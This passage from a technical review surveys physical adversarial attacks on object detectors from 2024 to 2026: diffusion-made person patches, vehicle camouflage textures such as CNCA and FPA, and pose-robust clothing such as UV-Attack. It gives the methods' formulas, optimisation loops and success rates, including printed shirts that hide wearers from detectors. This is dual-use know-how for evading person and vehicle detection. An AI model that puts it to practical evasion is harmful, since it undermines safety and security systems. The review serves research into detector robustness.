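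The optimiser updates the word's vector for 15 passes through the training photographs, then the starting noise for 200, and keeps alternating for 630 passes in total. Changing the vector changes the picture's subject, and changing the noise refines the picture within that subject. To update the noise, the optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient entry and adds momentum, so successive steps in the same direction reinforce each other.

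Diff-NAT limits the noise with $\tau = 0.2$ to keep it realistic. As printed, the formula clips the latent values to between −0.2 and 0.2, which would change about 84% of the values in standard normal noise. The limit presumably applies instead to the change from the starting noise.

An ablation on YOLOv3 partly supports the case for changing the subject. At 256 by 256 pixels, AP was 56.53 when the attack changed only the noise, 32.97 when it changed only the word's vector, and 22.87 when the full method changed both. But with the original prompt fixed and the patch enlarged to 512 by 512 pixels, changing only the noise gave 24.24, almost as good as the full method at the smaller size. Stable Diffusion works better at 512 pixels, so changing the subject may help partly by compensating for the small patch. Yan's group did not test the full method at 512 pixels.

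Other fixed prompts at 512 pixels gave AP as high as 60.11, so choosing the wrong subject can make the attack much weaker. An automatic search would avoid that risk even if it did not improve on the best fixed prompt.

### How strong the patches are

Yan and colleagues compared several methods on the 288 INRIA test photographs. The table gives the AP for each patch on the detector it was made for. A dash means they reported no result.

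| Detector | GAN (Hu's group) | DAP | Diffusion (Lin's group) | AdvLogo | Diff-NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | – | 32.63 | 28.51 | 45.13 | 22.87 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 6.54 | 8.21 | – | 5.63 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 24.65 | 14.95 | 60.92 | 13.71 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.70 | 16.98 | 23.15 | 78.17 | 9.64 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | – | 37.71 | 46.44 | 31.99 |

Diff-NAT is the strongest on all five, though its lead over the 2023 diffusion patches is only about one point on YOLOv4 and three on YOLOv3-tiny. It also transfers better overall, with an average AP of 37 when its patches attack the other detectors in the test, compared with 46 for the patches by Lin's group. In some cases the older patches transfer better. For example, the Diff-NAT patch for YOLOv4-tiny left YOLOv3 with an AP of 49.67, compared with 34.69 for the older patch.

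On YOLOv2, Yan's group compares Diff-NAT's score of 4.37 with 9.70 for PG-ECAP. They appear to have taken the second figure from the PG-ECAP paper, which reports the same value to two decimals. That paper's scores are on a different scale, because Li and colleagues used human labels as the ground truth, while Yan's group used the detector's own output on clean photographs. The five-point difference is therefore uncertain.

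AdvLogo's results in the table are far worse than those in its own paper. Miao and colleagues reported an mAP of 33.08 on YOLOv4 and 22.51 on YOLOv4-tiny, while Yan's group found 60.92 and 78.17. The GAN patches also did far worse when Miao's group tested them, with mAPs of 72.53 and 57.58 on these two detectors, compared with the 22.63 and 8.67 that Hu's group had reported. A different patch size or incomplete optimisation could explain such gaps, and AdvLogo's own tests used larger patches than its training did. Whatever the cause, these papers give only weak evidence for ranking AdvLogo against other methods.

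In AdvLogo's own tests, all patches were tested on the same seven detectors. On the detector each patch was made for, AdvLogo was much weaker than the noise-like patches, with an average mAP of 35 against 13. On detectors whose gradients the attack had not used, the averages were nearly equal, at 48 for AdvLogo and 47 for the noise-like patches. The GAN patches averaged 57 on the detector they were made for and 60 on the others. Miao and colleagues count it in AdvLogo's favour that the noise-like patches lost most of their lead when the detector changed, but AdvLogo transferred better than those patches for only three of the seven training detectors.

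Diff-NAT does not remove the imbalance that its paper describes. Lin and colleagues tested the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, which was made for YOLOv2, and measured an mAP of 2.68 on that detector, 22.51 on YOLOv3 and 12.89 on YOLOv4. The Diff-NAT patch for YOLOv2 scored 4.37, 50.97 and 30.08. These figures come from two papers, whose scores mostly agree where they overlap. Lower mAP means a stronger attack, so the natural-looking patch is almost as effective as the 2019 patch on YOLOv2 but much less effective on the other two detectors.

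Li and colleagues report an average mAP of 27.09 for PG-ECAP over six detectors, each attacked with its own patch. DAP averaged 28.69, the GAN patches 34.24 and a plain grey patch 66.02. PG-ECAP's average lead over DAP was small, but results varied widely between detectors. On YOLOv4, PG-ECAP was much weaker than DAP, with an mAP of 40.76 compared with 20.09. On the transformer-based DETR, the grey patch alone lowered mAP to 32.00 and PG-ECAP lowered it to 25.70, so covering part of the body may account for much of the effect there.

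Li's group describes PG-ECAP's transfer as strong, noting that its YOLOv4 patch averaged 41.75 on three other YOLO detectors, close to its score on YOLOv4 itself. The scores are close partly because the patch is weak on YOLOv4. The YOLOv2 patch scored 9.70 on YOLOv2 but between 36.04 and 55.86 on the other three detectors.

BadPatch is harder to rank because none of the other three papers tested it. Wang and colleagues consider it about as strong as the best conspicuous patches. That may be true on the detector a patch was optimised against, but optimising one of their patches against YOLOv3 raised its success rate on YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN by less than ten percentage points.

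### Ratings and printed tests

In the survey by Yan's group, 45 people each picked the four most natural-looking patches from a set of 16. One Diff-NAT patch, made for YOLOv3, was chosen by 75.56% of them. The other five Diff-NAT patches were each chosen by between 26.67% and 37.78%, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. The method can therefore produce a natural-looking patch, but most of its patches did not stand out clearly from the older ones.

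Li's group asked ten people to rate how well T-shirts with patches from nine methods matched a green natural background. PG-ECAP scored 5.56 out of 7, and the next best method scored 3.00. The setup strongly favours PG-ECAP, because its prompt specified leaf-like green and most of the other patches were unrelated to that setting. The ratings also measure how well a shirt blends into the background, not how much it looks like an ordinary shirt.

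The printed tests differ even more. Yan and colleagues attached 40 by 40 centimetre patches to volunteers and published photographs in which detectors miss the volunteers, but gave no success rate. Wang's group photographed printed BadPatch T-shirts and collected more than a thousand of the images in a dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K. Li and colleagues covered a long-sleeved shirt with copies of a PG-ECAP patch made for YOLOv5 and filmed it in a lobby, in a hallway, in a wood and on a lawn. The wearer spent 30 seconds each facing the camera, facing away, standing sideways and waving.

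YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 94.14% of frames on average, and the rate varied by less than three percentage points between the four places. The shirt also worked from the side, even though only its front and back carried a complete patch. Li's group suggests that parts of the pattern may be enough to disturb the detector. They did not design the patch to work in parts, whereas AdvTexture was optimised on random pieces of its pattern. They filmed someone in ordinary clothes for comparison but report no miss rate for that footage or for a shirt with an unoptimised leaf print, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from the green cloth itself.

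## From flat patches to whole vehicle surfaces, 2024 to 2026

The patches in the previous section are flat squares, and even the PG-ECAP shirt repeats one square across the cloth. Earlier vehicle camouflages such as FCA already covered the whole car, but their pixel-by-pixel optimisation produced conspicuous patterns. Since 2024, researchers have used diffusion models to generate the texture or to repaint the vehicle directly in a photograph. All AP values below are on a scale from 0 to 1, although some papers on vehicles report percentages.

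### Drawing a car's texture from a prompt

Lyu and colleagues presented the Customizable and Natural Camouflage Attack (CNCA) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The attacker types a prompt such as "colorful camouflage", and the text encoder turns it into a list of vectors, $F_{txt}$. CNCA joins an adversarial feature, $F_{adv}$, to this list and gives both to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which draws the texture $T$:

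$$T = \text{SD}\big([\,\kappa(F_{adv}),\; F_{txt}\,]\big)$$

The generator's attention layers accept additional vectors, so $F_{adv}$ works rather like a few invented words added to the prompt. In CNCA, the detector's gradient changes only these added vectors and leaves the user's own words intact, which helps preserve the style they describe. Diff-NAT, the person patch that turned a dog into other subjects, instead changed the vector of a word already in the prompt.

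Without a limit, the invented words could still outweigh the real ones, so the function $\kappa$ clips each entry of $F_{adv}$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The GAN attack of 2021 did the same with its latent values. The user has to choose $\tau$ by hand for each prompt.

The attack minimises its loss, so each update has to move against the gradient:

$$F_{adv} \leftarrow \kappa\big(F_{adv} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{adv}\big)$$

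Here $\eta$ is the step size. The paper has a plus sign in front of the gradient, presumably by mistake, since that would make the car easier to detect.

One pass from the prompt to the detector goes as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion draws a picture in 20 DDIM steps, and the program uses it as the car's UV map. Lyu's group first rearranged this map so that as much of the car's surface as possible is connected, because a picture spread over many separate pieces would lose its motif.
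2. A differentiable renderer draws the textured car from a chosen camera position.
3. A second network, the environmental feature renderer, receives this drawing together with an image of the car in the same pose from the CARLA driving simulator. It transfers the light and fog from the simulator's image to the textured car.
4. The program pastes the car into the simulated street, and YOLOv3 processes the result.

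Lyu's group trained the environment network beforehand on simulated cars in plain colours. They weighted each training image by the total image area divided by the area of the car, so that distant cars, which fill few pixels, would count as much as near ones. The images cover 16 combinations of sun height and fog density. The later attack tests used the same 16, so they don't show how well CNCA works in weather it was not optimised for.

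The loss combines three numbers for each predicted box: its overlap with the true box, its objectness and its probability of being a car.

$$D = \text{IoU}\cdot p_{obj}\cdot p_{car}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\log(1 - \max D)$$

Suppose the strongest box has an overlap of 0.9, an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.95. Then $D$ is 0.77 and the loss is 1.47. If the texture lowers the objectness to 0.4, $D$ falls to 0.34 and the loss to 0.42. The logarithm also gives more weight to views in which the detector is confident, since the slope of the loss is about 4.3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Including the overlap gives more weight to boxes that fit the car well.

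Because $F_{adv}$ is part of the text input, CNCA cannot use BadPatch's skipped gradient to save memory. Lyu and colleagues say CNCA's main limitation is the computing resources that backpropagation requires. They ran their experiments on eight graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each.

### CNCA's strength and appearance

Lyu's group optimised the texture against YOLOv3 and tested it on five other detectors. They also asked 45 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, to rate pictures of the cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural). The table shows both sets of results.

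| Texture | AP on YOLOv3 | Average AP on the other five | Average AP on all six | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.712 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 4.68 |
| Random pattern | 0.642 | 0.685 | 0.678 | – |
| DAS | 0.671 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 2.05 |
| FCA | 0.581 | 0.663 | 0.650 | 2.11 |
| DTA | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.541 | 1.86 |
| ACTIVE | 0.473 | 0.510 | 0.504 | 1.84 |
| CNCA | 0.485 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 2.84 |

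CNCA leads ACTIVE, the strongest of the older textures in this test, by only 0.009, which is too small to mean much, and ACTIVE is slightly stronger on YOLOv3. Still, matching ACTIVE is a better result than most natural-looking person patches achieved against conspicuous ones.

CNCA also transfers well. It lowered AP by 0.157 more than the random pattern did on YOLOv3, and by an average of 0.188 more on the five detectors whose gradients it had not used. The random pattern accounts for more than a third of CNCA's total effect, probably because any busy print hides the plain, shiny car surface that detectors were trained on.

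The comparison omits a stronger method by the same four researchers, RAUCA, a pixel-level camouflage with more accurate rendering. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) reports that RAUCA clearly outperformed ACTIVE and the other three older methods, and that it still worked at night, when the others failed.

Lyu and colleagues covered a 1:12 model of an Audi E-Tron with a printed CNCA texture and photographed it 96 times from different angles and distances. AP fell from 0.705 with normal paint to 0.363 with the texture on YOLOv3, from 0.917 to 0.692 on RetinaNet, and from 0.704 to 0.237 on SSD. They report no physical results for a rival camouflage or an unoptimised print, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the optimisation and how much from the car being colourful.

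CNCA's naturalness rating of 2.84 is 0.7 to 1 point higher than those of the older textures, but it is still below the middle of the scale and far from normal paint. A car may be harder to decorate inconspicuously than a T-shirt, because people expect pictures on shirts but few cars are covered in graffiti or camouflage. CNCA's results also vary with the prompt, and designs based on natural objects tend to be weaker than abstract ones.

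### Changing light and material inside the renderer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, object to adding environmental effects after the renderer has drawn the car, which is what CNCA does. (They are a different group from the one behind PG-ECAP.) Brightening the finished image changes all sides of the car alike, whereas a real lamp brightens only the side facing it.

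The Flexible Physical-camouflage Attack (FPA) includes a light source in the 3D scene. For every image, the program picks a random camera distance, height and direction, and one of three kinds of light: a point source, parallel rays or uniform light from all directions. It varies the light's intensity between 0.2 and 5 and the reflectivity of the car's surface between 0.5 and 1.5. Reflectivity matters because the same print can look different on matt and glossy material. This is again expectation over transformation, but the random changes now interact with the car's shape.

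FPA replaces only the painted areas and leaves the windows, tyres and grille as they are. It produces a UV map that users can print and cut into stickers for particular parts of the body, whereas ACTIVE projects one repeated pattern onto the car.

FPA uses its diffusion model very differently from CNCA. The texture begins as random noise, with the same random seed each time. A U-Net then processes it repeatedly, with some fresh noise added before each step:

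$$T_{k-1} = G_\theta(T_k + \epsilon_k)$$

After the last step, the program renders the texture, runs the detector and uses the gradient to change $\theta$, the weights of the U-Net. CNCA keeps its generator's weights fixed and changes only part of the input. The 2024 description of FPA includes neither a prompt nor a generator trained on pictures, so the network apparently learns what to draw from the detector and a few penalties. FPA generates textures step by step, as a diffusion model does, but without the prior training on ordinary pictures that CNCA gets from Stable Diffusion.

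Two of those penalties are familiar: total variation keeps the pattern smooth, and a non-printability score keeps its colours printable. The third is a concealment term meant to match the texture to its surroundings. Li and colleagues calculate the average background colour $c$, allow a margin $u$ on either side, and compare each texture pixel $T$ with both ends of this range. The sum simplifies:

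$$(T - (c-u))^2 + (T - (c+u))^2 = 2(T-c)^2 + 2u^2$$

The margin only adds a constant, so it does not affect the optimiser. The term pulls every pixel towards a single average colour, even pixels already within the permitted range. That may help a car blend into sand, but it does little to imitate the pattern of grass or leaves.

Concealment weakened the attack somewhat. Against YOLOv5, the attack success rate fell from 91.08% to 83.56% in desert scenes, from 92.59% to 87.27% on grass and from 87.86% to 84.89% on a highway. Li's group checked how well the camouflage matched its surroundings using only computed measures of colour and structure. The journal version, *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2026), adds a human evaluation and describes a controllable trade-off between attack strength and visual stealth.

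The main results appear to come from textures made without the concealment term. FPA's texture optimised on YOLOv5 lowered AP on that detector from 0.979 to 0.088, compared with 0.148 for RAUCA and 0.438 for ACTIVE. Averaged over all nine detectors tested, AP was 0.23 with FPA and 0.36 with RAUCA. Much of that lead depends on the detector used for optimisation. RAUCA's texture was optimised on YOLOv3, and when FPA's was too, its average AP was 0.34. On YOLOv3 itself, the two were practically equal, at 0.212 and 0.209.

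Li and colleagues also compared their diffusion network with direct optimisation of the texture's pixels. With the whole car covered, the diffusion version lowered YOLOv5's AP to 0.088, and the pixel version only to 0.493. A generator usually restricts the attack, but FPA can change all of its generator's weights, so it is much less restricted than CNCA. The pixel version was also weaker than RAUCA, another pixel-level method, which lowered AP to 0.148 in the same test.

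Their tests of the individual penalties suggest that the optimisation was also erratic. On YOLOv5, AP was 0.226 with the detection loss alone. Adding the smoothness penalty raised it to 0.534 and adding the printability penalty raised it to 0.281, but adding both lowered it to 0.088. It is hard to see why two penalties that each weaken the attack should strengthen it together.

Li's group printed the FPA texture and glued it to a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. On 100 photographs, YOLOv5 had an AP of 0.442 with FPA, compared with 0.995 for the unpainted model, 0.586 with RAUCA and 0.675 with ACTIVE. FPA was also the most effective of the five camouflages against the other three detectors. But YOLOv5's AP with FPA was five times as high as in the simulation, so varying the lighting in the renderer did not make the printed texture as effective as the simulated one.

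### Camouflage as image editing

CNCA and FPA need an accurate 3D model of the car and, for their main experiments, a simulator. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs instead, including aerial images and pictures of boats and aeroplanes. Its method repaints only the vehicle in each photograph.

The method has two styles, modelled on animal camouflage. The image-level style imitates a chameleon. It uses a ring of pixels around the vehicle as its reference, so a car on a gravel road should take on the look of gravel. A moving vehicle would need repainting whenever its surroundings changed, so the scene-level style imitates a grasshopper that looks like a leaf. Language models that accept images sort the photographs into types such as "lake" or "parking lot", and each type gets one common object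 as its reference. In the main tests, boats on lakes take on the look of water, and cars in parking lots take on the look of trees.

Fang and colleagues fine-tune a ControlNet to do the repainting. This extra network attaches to Stable Diffusion and lets pictures as well as words guide its output. The pictures include the reference, the vehicle's outline and its lightness (a black-and-white version that preserves its shape and shading).

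Training has two stages. In the first, which doesn't use the detector, the network learns to keep the vehicle's lightness while matching the average visual features of its surface to those of the reference. In the second, a detection loss trains the network to make the detector classify the vehicle as background, and a colour penalty keeps its output close to the results of the first stage.

This order keeps the detection loss from counting an image with no vehicle as a successful attack. Early in training, the network often fails to draw a vehicle at all, so a detector correctly reports nothing.

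The method also avoids backpropagating through many denoising steps by estimating the finished picture from a noisy latent in a single step during training and calculating the losses on that estimate. Because the attack changes the ControlNet's weights, it does not have to optimise each new photograph separately, and after training it can repaint a photograph in seven to eight seconds.

The table shows AP before and after repainting. ViTDet is a transformer-based detector, and LINZ is a set of aerial images from New Zealand.

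| Photographs and detector | Original | Image-level style | Scene-level style |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.856 | 0.150 | 0.166 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 0.914 | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 0.983 | 0.183 | 0.275 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 0.978 | 0.137 | 0.111 |

These large drops partly transfer to other detectors. On COCO vehicles repainted to fool Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 had an AP of 0.302 and YOLOv8 had 0.390. Most of the effect comes from the detection loss. After the first stage alone, AP on COCO with Faster R-CNN was still 0.672 and 0.651 for the two styles, so blending into the surroundings is not enough to hide a vehicle from a detector.

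Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 3.5 slightly strengthened the attack with the image-level style on LINZ but weakened it with the scene-level style on COCO. In the COCO tests, AP rose from 0.166 to 0.279 on Faster R-CNN and from 0.125 to 0.297 on ViTDet.

Fang's group compared the appearance of its vehicles with those from two older restyling methods, AdvCAM and Diff-PGD, both originally designed to fool image classifiers. Participants chose the vehicle that best matched the reference, and they picked the new method in 53.1% of image-level cases and 85.3% of scene-level cases. However, a car that resembles a tree may match its reference perfectly and still attract attention. In a second survey, participants chose the most natural-looking vehicle, but all the options were variants of the new method. The group did not compare its method with CNCA in either survey or in the detection tests.

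The main drawback of working without 3D shape is that the method produces a picture of a camouflaged vehicle rather than a texture for the vehicle itself. Given photographs of the same car from the front and the side, the method edits each one separately, so the patterns may not match where the views overlap. CNCA and FPA avoid this mismatch by optimising one UV map over many views.

The lightness channel is also ambiguous, because a dark area in a photograph may be shade, black paint or a surface curving away from the light, and one view is often not enough to tell which. The method therefore can't determine which colour to paint the real surface to match the edited picture. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest photographing real vehicles from several sides in future work. The image-level style also works less well in photographs taken from the ground, where the ring around a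 car can include a distant building or several unrelated objects.

In their physical test, Fang's group projected the edited pictures onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. They photographed the models with a phone close to the projector, so the viewpoint almost exactly matched the one each picture was made for. All 15 test images counted as successful attacks, but the confidence thresholds were unusually high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the COCO scenes. Some of the "hidden" vehicles still scored up to about 0.7, so a system with the common threshold of 0.5 would have reported them.

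They also tested whether a scene-level pattern still works in other places by pasting vehicles into five new backgrounds of the same type. AP on Faster R-CNN was 0.995 for the original vehicles and 0.382 for the repainted ones. The vehicles kept the same pose throughout, so this supports the claim that the camouflage works in different places but doesn't show whether it works from different angles.

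*R-PGA* (2026) keeps the 3D shape but replaces the usual triangle mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs. It uses a form of splatting in which the lighting can be changed.

### What pixel optimisation gained in the meantime

While these groups worked on appearance, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) improved the older approach of optimising a car's UV map pixel by pixel. It identified two faults in how the texture collects gradients from different views.

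The first concerns distance. Most points on a car's texture receive a gradient when the car is nearby and fills many pixels in the image, but a distant car fills few, so the renderer skips most of its texture. The update then changes only isolated points. Nearest gradient calibration fills these gaps by giving each skipped point the gradient of the nearest point that received one, if that point is within a set radius.

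The second fault is that different views can require opposite changes to the texture. Suppose a texture has only two adjustable values. One view requires the step (1, 0), another requires (−0.8, 0.6), and the first view has the higher loss. The plain average is (0.1, 0.3), which helps both views slightly. Liang and colleagues instead keep the first step unchanged and remove the part of the second that opposes it, which leaves (0, 0.6). The average is then (0.5, 0.3).

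This new step improves the first view five times as much as the plain average does, but slightly worsens the second. If the second view later has the higher loss, it gets priority. When two views require exactly the same change, the same procedure counts that change only once. Together, the two corrections increase computing time by less than a quarter.

Both corrections made the attack stronger. On YOLOv3, AP fell from 0.118 without them to 0.035 with gradient calibration alone, 0.086 with the second correction alone, and 0.022 with both. The abstract reports a lead over RAUCA of about 11 percentage points in attack success rate across angles, but this number is a difference in AP.

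On a printed 1:24 model, the attack was weaker than in the simulation, especially when the camera was low. Liang's group also found the attack weaker with a low camera in the simulation, and attributes this to the tyres, which the camouflage does not cover.

No test includes both CNCA and this texture, but ACTIVE appears in both papers and in the FPA paper. The next table shows two detectors' AP under each texture. The new textures were all optimised against YOLOv3, so Faster R-CNN is a black-box test for them.

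| Test by | Detector | Normal car | ACTIVE | RAUCA | New texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA) | YOLOv3 | 0.712 | 0.473 | – | 0.485 |
| Lyu and colleagues (CNCA) | Faster R-CNN | 0.771 | 0.520 | – | 0.504 |
| Li and colleagues (FPA) | YOLOv3 | 0.898 | 0.497 | 0.209 | 0.212 |
| Li and colleagues (FPA) | Faster R-CNN | 0.839 | 0.526 | 0.441 | 0.487 |
| Liang and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 0.902 | 0.322 | 0.132 | 0.022 |
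| Liang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0.957 | 0.461 | 0.233 | 0.146 |

CNCA looks more natural than ACTIVE, a method from 2023, and is no weaker as an attack. It does seem weaker than the best pixel-level texture of 2025, which would lower AP by about 0.3 more on both detectors if CNCA again performed about as well as ACTIVE. This is a rough estimate because the tests differ in weather, camera positions and rendering. Such differences can even reverse a ranking. On YOLOv3, FCA was weaker than ACTIVE in the CNCA test but stronger in the FPA test, where it reduced AP to 0.265.

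Some of this gap comes from the two gradient corrections rather than from appearance. Without them, the texture by Liang's group left Faster R-CNN with an AP of 0.410, not far below ACTIVE's 0.461. Both corrections act on gradients at the car's surface, before the gradients would reach an image generator, so in principle CNCA could use them too. The gap that remained would then be a better measure of how much a natural look weakens the attack. Liang and colleagues collected no naturalness ratings, so CNCA's advantage in appearance is known only relative to the older textures.

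## Clothing on moving bodies, 2024 to 2026

Unlike a car, a person changes shape when they bend, sit down or cross their arms. Most of the person patches described so far are flat pictures that a program pasted onto photographs. AdvCaT, the 2023 camouflage clothing, used 3D models of people but hardly changed their posture. Since 2024, several groups have tried to account for the wearer's movement, and three of them generate the print with a diffusion model.

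### What movement does to a pattern

A flat print 40 centimetres wide appears 20 centimetres wide when the wearer turns by 60 degrees, and it disappears at 90 degrees. Hu and colleagues, who developed AdvTexture, call the resulting loss of attack success catastrophic. Leaning forward or raising an arm stretches the cloth in some places and folds it in others, which tilts parts of the pattern or hides them in creases. Arms, bags and other people can cover more of the pattern, while the wearer's head and legs may remain visible to the detector.

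*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) tested printed shirts in videos of moving wearers. Its method warps the pattern during optimisation with a thin plate spline, which bends a flat picture smoothly. Outdoors, the attack success rate was 47%, compared with 36% for a version that used simpler transformations and 17% for a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method.

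Such a warp can imitate mild creases on the chest, but it cannot show how a shirt looks when its wearer crouches. That requires a 3D body with joints, and ideally a model of how cloth hangs on it. *3D Invisible Cloak* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) lists curvature, wrinkles, occlusion (something hiding part of the pattern) and viewing angle as the main physical difficulties. It applies 3D transformations to patches that are printed on clothes.

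### How UV-Attack varies the pose

Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, optimise one diffusion-made print over many poses of a computer-rendered person. (They are a different group from those behind PG-ECAP and FPA.) The attack starts by collecting poses. A pretrained network estimates the person's joint angles from a video, and Li's group adds poses from MPII, the dataset of body poses. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping bell curves. Sampling from this mixture gives poses that do not occur in the video. To keep every joint within its permitted range, the program converts each sampled value $u$ into an angle:

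$$\theta = a\tanh(u) + b, \qquad a = \frac{\theta_{max}-\theta_{min}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\theta_{max}+\theta_{min}}{2}$$

If an elbow can bend between 0 and 140 degrees, $a$ and $b$ are both 70. A sampled value of 0 then gives 70 degrees, a value of 1 gives 123 degrees, and no value gives more than 140.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) then draws the person in the sampled pose. A NeRF is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour $c$ and a density $\sigma$, which is close to zero in empty air. To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a ray $r$ from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours along it:

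$$C = \int T(t)\,\sigma(r(t))\,c(r(t), d)\,dt$$

Here $d$ is the viewing direction and $T(t)$ is the share of light not blocked by anything nearer to the camera. If the ray first meets hair that blocks 30% of the light and then a red shirt that blocks the rest, the pixel's colour is a mix of 30% hair colour and 70% red.

A dynamic NeRF also takes a person's pose as an input, so the same network can render the person standing or crouching. It learns from a short video of the person, whereas AdvCaT needs a calibrated 3D mesh.

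Changing the clothes in an ordinary NeRF is difficult because the colours are stored in the network's weights. UV-Attack therefore uses UV-Volume, a dynamic NeRF that outputs a body part and a position on that part's texture image for each pixel. UV-Attack looks up the colour in a separate step, so it can change the print by replacing the texture image. Changing the print takes less than half a second per rendered image, compared with 15 minutes to five hours for three other dynamic models. The detector's gradient also doesn't have to pass through the NeRF.

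Stable Diffusion generates the print in ten denoising steps. The program tiles it across the clothes, warps it with a thin plate spline to imitate creases, and places the rendered person in front of a photograph.

UV-Attack optimises the starting noise $z_T$. Lin and colleagues had added noise to a finished picture only up to half the maximum level, and Li's group argues that this leaves too little room to find a strong print. UV-Attack starts from pure noise and switches off classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the attack but makes the pictures look less natural.

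A wider search can also leave the optimiser stuck at a poor solution. UV-Attack therefore begins with particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the value of the loss and no gradient. It moves a group of candidate latents $z_i$, each with a velocity $v_i$:

$$v_i \leftarrow \omega v_i + c_1 r_1 (p_i - z_i) + c_2 r_2 (g - z_i), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + v_i$$

The best latent that candidate $i$ has found so far is $p_i$, and the best that any candidate has found is $g$. The random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ vary how strongly these two attract the candidate, and $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights. After 30 rounds with 50 candidates, the Adam optimiser takes the best latent and refines it with the detector's gradient for 300 epochs. The objective for both stages is

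$$\min_{z_T}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\eta,\tau,x_b}\big[\mathcal{L}_{det}(x \mid z_T, \theta, \eta, \tau, x_b)\big]$$

where $x$ is the rendered image, $\theta$ the pose, $\eta$ the camera position, $\tau$ the lighting and $x_b$ the background. The detection loss is the confidence of the box that best overlaps the person. This is expectation over transformation with the pose added to the random changes, so a print scores well only if it works in most poses.

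### What pose training adds

Li's group tested the prints on renderings of five people in 1,000 new poses from the same mixture. In a separate experiment, they kept the pose fixed during both optimisation and testing. The table shows attack success rates at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an overlap threshold of 0.1, for prints optimised on Faster R-CNN.

| Print | New poses, Faster R-CNN | One pose, Faster R-CNN | One pose, YOLOv8 |
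|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 6.75% | 22.54% | 6.50% |
| AdvCaT | 25.50% | 97.20% | 25.25% |
| Diffusion patch (Lin's group), tiled | 12.60% | 31.45% | 7.90% |
| UV-Attack, optimised in one pose | 25.40% | 98.36% | 49.50% |
| UV-Attack, optimised in many poses | 85.80% | – | – |

With a fixed pose, UV-Attack and AdvCaT perform almost equally on Faster R-CNN, and both succeed in only about a quarter of cases when the pose changes. (In the test with new poses, Li's group lists the one-pose version of UV-Attack under a different name, but it appears to be the same method.) Nearly all of UV-Attack's lead over AdvCaT on moving bodies therefore comes from optimising over many poses, and little comes from the diffusion model. AdvCaT might improve as much with the same training.

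The new poses favour UV-Attack because they came from the distribution it had trained on. When the optimisation used poses from a video instead of the mixture, the rate was still 82.50%. In another test, on five recorded movement sequences not used in the optimisation, UV-Attack averaged 79% and DAP, the person patch from 2024, averaged 38%.

The abstract's 49.5% for YOLOv8 comes from the test with a fixed pose, so it is weak evidence of how the print performs on a person who moves. The fixed-pose print also transferred better than AdvCaT to RetinaNet (75.95% compared with 45.65%) and FCOS (64.50% compared with 35.20%), but the two were nearly equal on Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR. A UV-Attack print optimised on YOLOv3, however, succeeded in only 23.26% of cases on Faster R-CNN. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AdvCaT also transfers unevenly and suggest optimising against several detectors.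 Li's group tried this with UV-Attack, optimising on Faster R-CNN alone for 300 epochs and then adding YOLOv3, and the print became stronger against five of six other detectors.

For the physical test, Li's group printed the pattern on long-sleeved tops and trousers. In three videos of about a minute each, the success rate against Faster R-CNN was 84% in a hallway, 83% on a lawn and 80% in a library. In six other scenes, with 100 frames each and distances of one to five metres, it was between 92% and 98%. The group does not explain the difference. It reports a rate of 25% for AdvCaT clothes but none for ordinary clothes.

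The print's success rate also depends on who wears it. When Li's group optimised the print on one person and tested it on a rendering of another, the rate fell by 20% to 35%, which they attribute to differences in body shape and movement. In the physical tests, they adapted an existing print to each new person by optimising it for 100 more epochs.

### Creases and whole videos

UV-Attack moves the body realistically but only warps the texture to imitate creases. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulate the cloth itself, although they do not use a diffusion model. They start from photographs of real garments and adjust the positions of coloured control points, much as AdvCaT does. A pretrained cloth simulator then makes the shirt and trousers hang, stretch and fold on a walking figure, in fabrics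 ranging from light and soft to heavy and stiff.

Their loss covers a whole walking sequence and gives more weight to frames $x_t$ in which the detector is confident:

$$\mathcal{L}_{seq} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma \mathcal{L}(x_t)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma \mathcal{L}(x_k)}}$$

The weighting parameter $\gamma$ is set to 2. In a sequence of two frames with losses of 0.9 and 0.1, the first has a weight of 83%, so the optimiser mainly reduces the loss on the frame where the wearer is easier to detect.

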